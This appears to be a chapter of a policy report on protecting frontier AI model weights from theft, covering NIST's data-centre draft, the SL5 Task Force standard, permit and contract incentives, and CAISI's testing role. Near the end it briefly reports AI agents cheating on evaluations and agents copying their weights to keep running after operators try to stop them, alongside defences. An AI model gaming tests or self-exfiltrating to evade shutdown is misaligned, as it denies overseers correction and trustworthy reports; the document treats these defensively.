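The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which NIST published on 27 July 2026, just over a year after the plan, is the first federal result of the plan's call for standards. CAISI and NIST's computer security staff produced it jointly, and NIST took comments until 25 September.

Guo and Tomlinson write that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data centres. Their analysis is a first step towards a standard. They start from supercomputers, for which NIST has already published a threat analysis and then a set of security controls, and ask what is different about AI. They divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and list the threats to each. The controls would come in later publications, as they did for supercomputers.

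The draft covers only the computing environment. A related project is responsible for the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, so the vetting and physical security that Anthropic and IFP also wanted are left for later. Guo and Tomlinson discuss insiders, though, and count AI agents among them because agents act on their own inside the system.

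The draft's recommendations are mostly general. It says operators should check every request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network, log what users ask and what the model answers, and require human approval for critical steps such as releasing a model. It describes confidential computing as promising but doesn't include the detailed requirements Anthropic had hoped for. For high-security sites, Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on how fast data can enter and leave, but don't propose a figure. They also don't sort the measures by the strength of the attacker, as RAND does, so a lab can't tell from the draft what it would need to defend against a state.

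The draft is broader in scope than the plan, though, because it covers the training of models as well as their use and applies to AI data centres in general. By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve. The White House asked for standards for military and intelligence data centres, but the first result is a document that private companies may use voluntarily and that the military and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow. This somewhat supports the view that the standards would spread to the labs. It also brings the result closer to what Anthropic wanted, although NIST would still have to write the standard.

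FAI had suggested a quicker route in February 2026. It recommended starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and noting where training clusters need something different. In the meantime, it said, operators should treat checkpoint storage and the management network as their most sensitive systems, and write response plans for events such as stolen weights or a poisoned training run. FAI argued that labs would otherwise either treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules.

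### The SL5 Task Force

The most detailed work on securing training clusters is happening outside the government. The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025, the month the submissions were due, as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology. By the time it released its first draft standard, its technical track had about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's named contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though it notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

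The task force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and vetted staff. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The proposed network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in smaller, more restricted areas called weight enclaves, where chips run only software that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers work in the wider network and do not handle the weights directly. The enclaves sit in shielded racks that block leaking signals, inside buildings with double-door entrances. People who enter unescorted need the highest level of vetting and must work in pairs. In data centres where broken hardware needs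 replacing every hour or so, the rule on unescorted entry alone could require a large staff of thoroughly vetted technicians.

The enclave's last defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which should work even if everything else fails. If the hardware lets out only one megabit per second, the theft that took 44 hours in the earlier example would take about 185 days, by which time the model may be out of date. Researchers inside the lab could still use the model, because that rate is enough for about 20,000 words per second.

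The same limit makes it very hard to train one model at several sites, because the chips have to exchange updates that, without compression, are about as large as the model itself. Under the draft, any transfer too big for the limit must be carried between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and synchronize once a day by courier, but admit that distributed training may be infeasible.

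Companies are moving in the opposite direction. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time. One reason is that few places can supply enough electricity to a single site. Anthropic expected that training one frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027, the output of several nuclear power plants. A lab that follows the SL5 draft might therefore have to choose between a smaller model and a very large new power supply. Thiergart and colleagues list the security of long-distance links among their open questions and ask for evidence that could justify relaxing the rule.

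They are also unsure whether a company can vet people well enough. Their five levels of vetting run from basic checks to interviews with the employee and their references, followed by close monitoring. They call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, and think labs may need help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. The White House left faster clearances for lab staff out of the plan, so companies may not be able to meet this part of SL5 on their own.

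The draft's network supports training and internal use. It has no outside connection, so a lab that sells access to a model would have to keep a copy somewhere less protected. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the most valuable models to be the ones that labs use internally to automate their own research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so SL5 could arrive a year after the models it is meant to protect.

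## Permits, contracts and legal duties

The SL5 draft is voluntary, like almost everything that agencies and outside groups have written for the labs since the plan. A lab can agree with all of it and still decide that it costs too much. Several submitters therefore wanted the government to offer labs something in exchange for security or penalize those that do without it.

### What would make a lab pay

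IFP argued that a lab racing its rivals has too little reason to protect itself against foreign states. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that protecting a new cluster against states costs a lab $1 billion and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $4 billion. The protection is then worth $400 million to the lab, and the government could make up the $600 million difference.

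| Lever | When the lab will pay for protection |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and power for protected clusters | The time saved is worth more than $600 million. At $250 million a month, three months are enough |
| Federal contracts for protected labs only | The profit on those contracts is more than $600 million |
| Direct government help with security | The help saves the lab more than $600 million |
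| A legal duty with fines | The fine times the chance of getting caught is more than $600 million. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to be over $3 billion |

Making permits or contracts conditional on security works only if labs can't get the same benefits without it. For a legal duty to work, someone must be able to tell whether a lab is secure, which is difficult because weak and strong security look the same until someone attacks.

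### Special Compute Zones

The Institute for Progress's main proposal concerned permits and power. It asked the government to create "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts.

1. The president appoints an "AI Infrastructure Czar" who knows the energy industry and can work with companies on ambitious security projects.
2. The government chooses the regions. A training cluster can go almost anywhere with enough power, so officials can pick places where building is easy, such as federal land, retired coal plants and sites near nuclear plants. With only a few regions, fewer parties have to agree and companies can share the cost of new power infrastructure.
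3. Agencies use their national security powers to remove delays. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, the government can move a project's orders for gas turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders, and it can lend money. Environmental laws also have exemptions for emergencies and national security.
4. Agencies adopt each other's "categorical exclusions", which are lists of activities that do not need a full environmental review.
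5. In return, the companies accept security requirements strong enough to protect their technology from America's adversaries.

For the most advanced sites, IFP proposed starting with four existing standards. CMMC Level 3 is the top tier of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. FedRAMP High is the strictest set of controls for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. NIST's SP 800-171 covers sensitive government information on contractors' computers, and FIPS 140-3 is the federal standard for encryption products.

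Auditors and suppliers already know these standards, but together they offer less than the list suggests, because CMMC Level 3 incorporates SP 800-171 and all four grew out of the need to protect the government's own information. IFP conceded that they were not "complete and well-targeted" against the most sophisticated attackers. It wanted officials to fill the gap with direct help, from security design to hardware research. This help would also lower the lab's costs, so the proposal uses two of the levers at once. IFP did not explain who would decide whether a company had done enough in the areas the standards do not cover.

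One weakness of trading faster permits for security commitments is that the company gets its permit at the start but has to pay for guards, monitoring and slower work for as long as the cluster runs. Once the cluster is running, the government can hardly take back the months it saved the company. A loan or a lease gives officials leverage for longer, because they can write the security terms into it and enforce them for years.

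The government's bargaining power also depends on ordinary permits staying slow, since a fast permit is no longer a reward if everyone gets one. Priority for turbines and transformers would keep its value longer, because only some customers can be served first.

IFP's size threshold leaves another gap, because a lab that trains a model in a five-gigawatt zone will usually also run it in smaller data centres, each of which needs a copy of the weights. A thief would prefer the least protected copy. The requirements would close this gap only if they applied wherever the company keeps the weights, which would make the bargain much more expensive for the lab.

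### An earlier bargain and its repeal

A similar bargain was already federal policy when IFP made its proposal. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on federal land and lease them to companies for data centres that could train frontier models. The data centres were meant to be fully operating by the end of 2027.

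Security came into the process at every stage:

- Applicants had to describe their proposed lab security measures, including who and what could enter the site, and the departments had to consider security when choosing the winners.
- The leases had to require companies to follow standards for cyber, supply chain and physical security. These covered "AI model weights" by name. NIST and the AI Safety Institute would choose from the available standards, and the institute would write new security guidelines for frontier training.
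- Companies had to sign an agreement with the institute so that it could help evaluate their models for national security risks.
- They had to report their investors, and to limit the involvement of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds.
- Within a year, the Defense Department had to issue regulations to protect the computing hardware on its sites, based on FedRAMP's high-impact standards and backed by penalties. The Energy Department had to impose much the same rules on its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

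This solved IFP's timing problem, since a company would have had to follow the terms for as long as it held the lease. But the two departments could drop some of the terms if they judged that these did not serve national security, so the protection was less certain than it looks from the list. It would also have covered only labs that built on federal land.

Besides security measures, the order required companies to pay the full cost of the project and a market rent, match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power, and buy some American-made chips or help a supplier qualify to make them. The departments would also favour applicants with high labour standards. Each condition made the land and the faster permits less valuable to a company. A lab that found the conditions too expensive could build on private land, where none of the security terms applied.

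President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out, in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained that the old order would have burdened data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the order's security terms. The Defense Department's regulations had not been due until January 2026, so the repeal probably removed future protection more than anything the labs were already doing.

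| | IFP's zones | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sites | Clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | Data centres able to train frontier models, on federal land | Mainly projects that need over 100 megawatts or have $500 million committed |
| What the company gets | Faster permits, priority for equipment, finance | A lease and faster permits | Faster permits, federal land, possible loans, grants and tax incentives |
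| Protection of weights | Existing standards plus direct help | Standards chosen by NIST and the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |

The July order offers companies much of what IFP wanted to give them in exchange for security, and it covers projects as small as one-fiftieth of IFP's minimum size. In the example above, the lab now gains its $750 million from faster construction whether or not it protects the cluster, so protection again costs the lab $600 million more than it returns.

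The plan also calls for new categorical exclusions for data centres, wider use of a federal process that coordinates the permits for large projects, and federal land for data centres and their power plants. The heading of this part ends with "while Guaranteeing Security", which refers to keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure. The plan does not require companies to protect weights in exchange for faster permits. IFP's proposal is therefore graded *adopted* for the permits and *left out* for the security requirements.

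Agencies could still add their own security terms. Under the July order, the Commerce Department has some say over which projects get financial support, and the Defense Department can lease land on its bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". That phrase most naturally refers to the safety of the base, but a determined official could read it more broadly. A company that disliked the terms could still get a faster permit for private land.

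### Selling to the government

Anthropic proposed "meaningful incentives" for better security through procurement requirements for systems that support federal deployments. It also asked for faster permits and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, but it did not suggest making faster permits conditional on security. The procurement requirements would affect only labs that want federal customers. On a narrow reading, a lab could meet them by building a secure system for federal agencies and leaving its main training cluster unchanged.

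Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) called the labs' defences "woefully inadequate" and proposed that the intelligence agencies offer them regular penetration tests. Labs that refused would lose their eligibility for defence contracts and other sensitive government work. The tests would be compulsory for labs that leased federal sites. The agencies and federal law enforcement would help to fix any weaknesses the testers found.

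A penetration test checks a lab's actual defenses, so a lab cannot pass with paperwork alone. Labs may have mixed feelings about letting an intelligence agency break into their networks, since the testers could learn a great deal about the business. ARI expected most labs to welcome the help and saw contract requirements as a backup in case they did not. It also wanted labs with government contracts to prove that their models have robust safeguards against helping to make bioweapons. A contract with more conditions has to be worth more to a lab for the lab to accept it.

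The White House evidently has no objection in principle to using contracts to influence frontier labs, since the plan says the government should buy only from frontier language model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan also calls for agreements with cloud companies that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Those agreements would have been a natural place for security terms, but the plan does not ask for any. Anthropic's request is graded *left out*.

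Congress came closer five months later, in the defence law of December 2025 that also ordered the NSA's guidance on theft. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that section 1513 of the law directs the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must then write the framework into its contracting rules and the CMMC programme, so that it applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. OSIbeyond, which sells compliance services, says in *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* that the framework covers model weights, source code, training data and algorithms, among other things.

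This is the closest federal law has come to Anthropic's request, and it uses a certification scheme that IFP had named. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists the section. Its effect on lab security depends on how broadly the framework applies. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* quotes the framework's purpose as "to mitigate risks to the Department of Defense" from using the technology, and a stolen copy of a commercial model is not obviously a risk of that kind. But a lab usually sells the military the same model as everyone else, or a version of it, so the weights that matter to the department are already on the lab's own servers. The department could reasonably apply the framework to the training cluster, or it could cover only the data centre where the military's copy runs, as the plan does.

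The department must also weigh the cost of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Officials who count only the benefits to the military will tend to choose weaker measures than the country needs, much as a lab does when it counts only its own losses.

The CMMC programme could help detect non-compliance because it does not rely only on contractors' self-reporting. Freshfields says companies had accepted earlier defence security requirements without investing the time and resources to fully understand and comply with them. Companies that acted early gained a competitive edge. Something similar could happen among AI developers, which would give labs with good security a commercial reason to support strict rules.

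The neighbouring Section 1512 requires a policy to protect the military's own systems against risks such as data poisoning and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Defense Department also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on the gaps in its practices and any new powers it needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A request for powers over suppliers' own security would matter to the labs.

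### Security terms for exports

The White House attached security conditions to federal help for AI companies that build abroad. Its plan proposes a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign customers a complete package of American hardware, models, software and applications. Once the Commerce Department selects a group, bodies such as the Export-Import Bank help to arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". In July 2025, President Trump signed an order setting up the programme. According to GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure*, the packages have to include cybersecurity measures.

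IFP wanted this kind of exchange within the US, with government finance in return for security. OpenAI proposed a similar exchange for data centres in friendly countries. The plan doesn't specify the security requirements or mention model weights, and the condition covers only deals that the government helps to arrange, so the grade is *adopted with a different scope*.

There are good reasons for stricter rules abroad, where the host government may itself be a threat and chips can end up on the black market. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. But securing a model's copies abroad does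 little to protect it if other copies are in the United States, where the plan sets no security requirements for the labs.

### Audits and legal duties

Some submitters wanted the government to check the labs' security or require it. The Center for AI Policy made third-party national security audits of advanced AI its first priority. The audits would help security agencies understand the threats and "verify the security of America's leading technologies". The center also wanted the government to insist that frontier developers take part in emergency planning.

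Audits make fines more effective. In the earlier example, a fine had to be over $3 billion because inspectors caught only one offender in five. If auditors caught four in five, a fine of just over $750 million would be enough. Audits can also work without fines, because customers, insurers and investors can react to a bad result if they hear about it. Publishing the details would show attackers where to look, so auditors would have to publish only a grade or a summary.

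Anthropic accepted the idea of a legal duty to test models. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, but that the government first needed the ability to produce and weigh such evidence. Its argument concerned what models can do, such as helping to make biological weapons, and did not extend to theft. But the theft of a model that can help to make such weapons would also be dangerous, so the evidence that would justify compulsory testing would also justify compulsory security.

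Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but does not require labs to protect their models. The order sets up secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

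That part of the order makes the government's access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These conditions serve mainly to stop the model leaking from the government. A lab might need that reassurance before agreeing to take part, but the order contains no matching condition for the lab's own servers.

The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use the section as their legal basis for a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing, and Congress could still create a licence.

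Lawyers have questioned how voluntary the arrangement will remain. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks its reputation and closer scrutiny from national security officials. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Labs would find it hard to estimate the cost of this kind of informal pressure. The pressure also depends on who is in office, so it is a poor basis for spending on hardware and buildings that take years to finish.

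States can impose duties of their own, and the White House has tried to discourage them. In the plan, the White House wants agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and to limit the money if the rules might make it less effective. It adds that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. IFP had wanted the government to use its money for a different purpose, to persuade labs to improve their security. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the order's aim as protecting AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws, and mentions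 a national legislative framework that the president proposed in March 2026.

| Request | Closest action in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and federal land for AI clusters (IFP) | Permit exclusions and federal land for data centres | Adopted |
| Security requirements in return (IFP) | Keep foreign adversaries' technology out | Left out |
| Security conditions in federal procurement (Anthropic) | Buy only from developers whose models are free of ideological bias | Left out |
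| Penetration tests as a condition of contracts and leases (ARI) | None | Left out |
| Third-party national security audits (Center for AI Policy) | Government evaluations in partnership with developers | Adopted with a different scope |
| Security requirements for data centres abroad (OpenAI) | Security requirements for export packages | Adopted with a different scope |

### Should the duties be binding?

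The White House defends voluntary measures mostly as a way to protect innovation. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and the White House's 2026 fact sheet argues that the government should work with the leading AI companies rather than stifle them. This argument is stronger against broad AI regulation than against security rules, because the theft of a model reduces the US lead that the White House wants to protect.

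A practical argument against compulsory standards is that none had been written for training clusters when the plan came out, and even IFP thought the existing ones incomplete. If Congress had required labs to follow them, the labs would have spent money and scarce security staff time on rules meant mainly for government files. Congress is also slow to amend statutes, and the clusters change every year. And a lab that fears a fine has less reason to tell an agency about a break-in.

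The best reason for a binding duty is that a thief needs to steal from only one lab. Suppose five labs have equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of having its model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 67%. If all five labs cut their risk to 5%, that chance falls to about 23%. If four do so and the fifth stays at 20%, it is about 35%.

On these invented figures, voluntary action by four labs achieves most of what a duty on all five would achieve. But this holds only if hackers keep treating every lab alike. A competent intelligence service would notice that four labs had become harder to steal from and concentrate on the fifth, raising its risk well above 20%. Much of the other labs' spending would then do the country little good. The four labs would also bear costs that the fifth avoided, which gives them a reason to stop.

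Security conditions on leases, loans and contracts are a reasonable compromise. Agencies can start with existing standards and update the terms as better ones appear, and a lab that finds the terms too burdensome can decline. But the lab that declines may be the one that most needs protecting. The government also gave up much of its bargaining power in July 2025, when it offered fast permits without requiring security measures in return. Of the remaining options, section 1513 looks the most promising, if the Defense Department applies it to the places where labs train their models.

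A general duty to meet a detailed standard would be hard to defend before NIST has finished one. Labs could be required to undergo regular penetration tests before then, since the testers need only try to reach the weights and report how far they got. ARI proposed requiring such tests for labs on federal land. Congress could extend the requirement to every lab whose models the NSA places in its top category for hacking ability, using a list the government already has to draw up.

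## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, was the government's main tester of frontier models before June 2026, when the NSA gained a formal say over which AI models count as especially capable at hacking. The White House gave CAISI a part in 17 of the plan's actions, including the one on protecting AI developers. The office had a different name when the submitters wrote about it, and it has since been renamed again.

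### From safety institute to standards center

The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's list of past news shows that the institute and its British counterpart tested a model before its release, and that the institute drafted guidance to help developers measure and reduce risks.

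Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This was 80 days after the deadline for submissions, so the submitters were writing about an institute that might not survive. When the plan came out 50 days after the announcement, the office had a new name and a written list of duties.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the institute badly, since companies dealt with it voluntarily. The center, he said, would evaluate and enhance American innovation while making sure that commercial AI systems stayed secure. He gave it six duties:

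- work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
- compare the abilities of American and adversary AI systems, and track how widely people use the foreign ones;
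- look for weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate its tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help the United States to dominate international AI standards.

None of these duties mentions model theft or the security of the companies that make models. The first comes closest, because "the security of AI systems" could include protecting their weights.

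Observers disagreed about how much the center had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated the change as a new name for the same core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The center's duties support MacKenzie's view on testing, because it kept the agreements with developers and the tests for hacking and weapons. The rest of the duties support Carvao's view, since half of the full list concerns foreign AI or foreign rules.

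### What the submitters wanted from the institute

Anthropic, which had worked with the institute since the Biden years, asked the government to preserve it and build on its agreements with labs. The company also asked for classified computing for the tests. Checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires comparing its answers with classified information, which can't be done on an ordinary server.

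IFP wanted the White House or the Commerce Department to give the institute a national security mission and have it report to the officials who make security decisions. Discovering a dangerous ability changes little if only the testers know about it. IAPS would accept a restructured institute or a new body, as long as the federal government kept one centre for this work.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly asked for government facilities where experts could test models. These organizations mostly wanted the institute to examine models and keep expertise in the government. They looked mainly to NIST and the security agencies for help protecting the labs.

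| Request | Closest action in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the institute and build on its agreements (Anthropic) | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| Classified computing for tests (Anthropic) | Wider use of classified computing by agencies | Adopted with a different scope |
| A national security mission (IFP) | CAISI leads tests for national security risks | Adopted |
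| Reports to security decision-makers (IFP) | None | Left out |
| One federal centre, whatever its form (IAPS) | CAISI's part in 17 actions | Adopted |

The institute's future was the subject on which submitters got most of what they wanted, but Lutnick had decided most of it before the plan came out. The White House provided for national security agencies to collaborate on some of the tests, so they would presumably see some of the results, but it did not make anyone responsible for passing those results to the people who decide how to respond.

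### Seventeen actions

The plan names CAISI in 17 actions, under 11 of its 30 headings. Only 16 of the actions are different, because the instruction to work with the security agencies and research institutions to build and update AI evaluations related to national security appears under both frontier models and biosecurity.

| Subject | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models, and the people and methods for it | 6 | Test frontier models for national security risks; recruit leading researchers |
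| Foreign AI | 3 | Check Chinese models for censorship; look for backdoors in adversaries' systems |
| Reliable AI systems, and what to do when they fail | 4 | Research on how models work inside; plans for responding to AI incidents |
| Protection against attackers | 3 | Help AI developers to protect themselves; data centre standards; the AI-ISAC |

Thirteen of the 16 actions are mainly about what AI systems can do or how they behave. The other three are about protection. One covers data centre standards for the military and the intelligence agencies, and another covers the AI-ISAC, which is for critical infrastructure. Only the third, on AI developers, is about protecting the labs, and CAISI shares the lead on it with much larger agencies.

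The plan puts CAISI alone in charge of four actions. It is to test frontier models for national security risks, assess adversaries' AI, examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare evaluation methods. All four are testing work, which suits an office whose staff had been doing it since the Biden administration.

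The action on adversaries' AI combines two of Lutnick's six duties almost word for word. The action on AI developers has no counterpart in his list, so protecting the labs was a job the White House added in July.

### How tests and protection depend on each other

The expected harm from the theft of a model is the probability of the theft multiplied by the damage someone could do with the stolen copy. Testing the model's abilities helps estimate that damage.

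Suppose a lab has two models and can put only one behind its strictest controls. Without those controls, each has a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year. From tests, the lab estimates that a hostile hacking unit could do $5 billion of damage with the first model but only $200 million with the second. The expected annual losses are $500 million and $20 million, so the strict controls are worth 25 times as much on the first model. Without the tests, the lab would have to guess, perhaps from each model's size or training cost.

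To estimate the damage a stolen model could do, testers have to examine the version a thief would have, which is more dangerous than the one customers use. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and run filters on their own servers to catch what gets through. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the filters, and can remove much of the refusal behaviour with some further training. Tests of the public version therefore understate the damage.

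Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets a model at most 30 days before trusted partners do. By then, valuable checkpoints have long been on the lab's servers, and the lab may have used the finished model internally for months. If the government's test is the first sign that a model needs protection against theft by states, a thief has already had plenty of time to steal it. To protect the model in time, a lab would have to forecast its abilities before training or test checkpoints during training, and strengthen security before the results become alarming.

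Tests of foreign models help to estimate how much a rival would gain from a theft, because they measure how far behind the rival is. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 that beat the best American models at some tasks, such as designing the visible part of websites, but trailed the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. Stealing an American model would therefore have gained a rival little on the tasks where Kimi K3 was ahead. Tests can't show how a rival caught up, though, because good research, distillation and theft could all produce the same score.

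Testing models and securing labs are still different jobs. Testers need machine learning experts, good test questions and remote access to the model. Security teams need network engineers, people who understand foreign intelligence services, and access to the lab's servers, buildings and staff records. Testers usually want to publish their methods so that others can find mistakes in them, but a security team that published a lab's weak points would help attackers.

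The two jobs could also conflict if one office did both. A lab that opens its network to the office for a security review may worry that what the office learns will affect how it judges the lab's next model. The office could assign the jobs to separate teams, but that is hard to do convincingly with a small staff.

The plan does not connect the two jobs, since none of its actions has CAISI or anyone else recommend a level of protection based on a model's test results. Writing a first version of such a rule wouldn't require new research. The rule might be, for instance, that a model able to do weeks of expert hacking work alone should be protected at SL4 on RAND's scale. Nobody can reach that level quickly, but labs would know which models to start with.

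### Agreements and evaluations since the plan

CAISI kept the relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic that it had inherited. After the plan came out, NIST announced work with American developers and described it as a task President Trump had given CAISI through the plan. The announcement repeated the phrase "leading American AI developers" from the plan's action on protecting them. This shows that somebody at NIST took the action as an instruction, even though it has no legal force.

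CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Under the memorandum, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI systems when the government buys them. The government could use these purchases to ask how sellers protect their model weights, as Anthropic had wanted, but the memorandum is about evaluation.

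CAISI's published assessments have dealt with Chinese models. It evaluated several from DeepSeek after the plan came out, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, later, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have open weights, so CAISI could download them without permission. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's consent, and it cannot compel access for its unclassified work.

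In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused companies including DeepSeek and Z.ai of copying American models through distillation. CAISI had studied products from both companies but was not one of the agencies behind the advisory. Its comparisons could have helped show what the companies gained from distillation, if it has ever examined that question.

The rest of its output mostly concerns how to measure AI systems well. NIST published a paper on the statistics of language model tests and another on monitoring AI systems after release. The center's research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations. This work is relevant to preventing theft because a test that a model can cheat on is a poor basis for deciding how closely to guard that model.

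CAISI has done some work that bears more directly on lab security. It helped produce NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres and, with the NSA and CISA, the October 2026 practices for incidents that AI agents cause. According to the National Law Review, the three agencies single out copying model weights as one way an agent could keep running after its operators try to stop it. Their defences include giving each agent as little access as possible, allowing network connections only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway, and using systems that operators discard afterwards.

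Someone trying to steal the weights from outside would face the same gateway. But a human thief can also bribe a technician or carry out a disk, and practices written for misbehaving software don't cover these methods.

### The White House and the NSA take over

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Straight Arrow reported that the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days because of his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

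Burns's removal matters for lab security. Anthropic had asked for more government help against theft than any other developer, but in February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It would be strange for a lab to show its weak points to a government that treats having worked there as a disqualification.

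Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed people, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The same people said White House officials had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The center kept testing models internally. The halt was not complete, because the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June, appeared on NIST's website.

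The order moved the most sensitive tests, which measure models' hacking skills, to the NSA. Anthropic had asked for classified testing, which now exists, but at a different agency than Anthropic had in mind. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

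There are good reasons to give the job to the NSA, which employs some of the government's best hackers, has classified computers, and has staff who know what foreign services can do. But outsiders learn very little. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it the following month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

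Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the Defense Department, and they take no money from the developers. NIST would write public criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to models.

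Those criteria would matter for preventing theft because every trusted partner with early access gives attackers another place to try to reach a model. The break-in through a contractor's access to Mythos Preview showed this. There are currently no public rules on how well such a partner must protect itself, but NIST could include some in its criteria.

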